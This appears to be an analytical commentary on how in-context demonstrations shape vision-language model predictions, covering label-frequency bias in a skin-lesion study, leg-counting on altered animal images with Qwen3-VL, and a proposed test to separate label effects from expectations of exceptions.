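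Models do pick up how common a label is in their demonstrations. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues asked three commercial models whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions. The models predicted malignancy more often when more of the demonstrations were malignant. When the malignancy rate in the demonstrations differed between patients with light and dark skin, the predictions followed each group's rate, with gaps of up to 30 points. The effect was weaker for men and women in chest X-rays, where the models were worse at telling the groups apart.

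Balancing the leg counts removes the simplest version of this effect, since no number is more common than another. But a model that recognises the animals could still learn how often the label differs from the species' usual leg count.

The losses on original animals don't by themselves show whether a model expects exceptions. A model that does should sometimes report an extra or missing leg on a normal puma, but the equation predicts losses of about the same size from ordinary miscounts alone. The paper doesn't specify which wrong numbers the models gave.

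The demonstrations may have made Qwen3-VL 32B less likely to give the usual number even when it had no evidence against it. In the test that hid the legs, it scored 24.3 per cent. If it had fallen back on memory, it should have scored about 32.1 per cent, as it did without demonstrations. Blank demonstration pictures with leg counts as labels also left it slightly below its starting point. This is weak support, because hiding tokens could also have disrupted the model's answers in other ways.

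Other results suggest that expecting exceptions explains at most part of the gain. Plain shapes, which have no exceptions, produced about half of it. Alzahrani and colleagues' warning that some images were altered added only 4.3 points on counterfactual images, though the comparison is loose because "some" implies a much lower rate than nine in sixteen.

A direct test would keep the labels fixed and change only how many animals have an unusual number of legs. One prompt could show two-legged birds and four-legged mammals, and another four-legged birds and two-legged mammals, with the labels "two" and "four" in the same proportions in both. If only the prompt with unusual animals helped, the labels could not be the reason. Testing each prompt on ordinary animals as well would show how many correct answers the model loses on them in exchange for the improvement.

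Based on the published figures for Qwen3-VL 32B and 235B, sixteen mixed demonstrations raise overall accuracy at leg counting only if more than about 18 per cent of the animals have an unusual number of legs. In a collection of ordinary photographs, the demonstrations would mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones.
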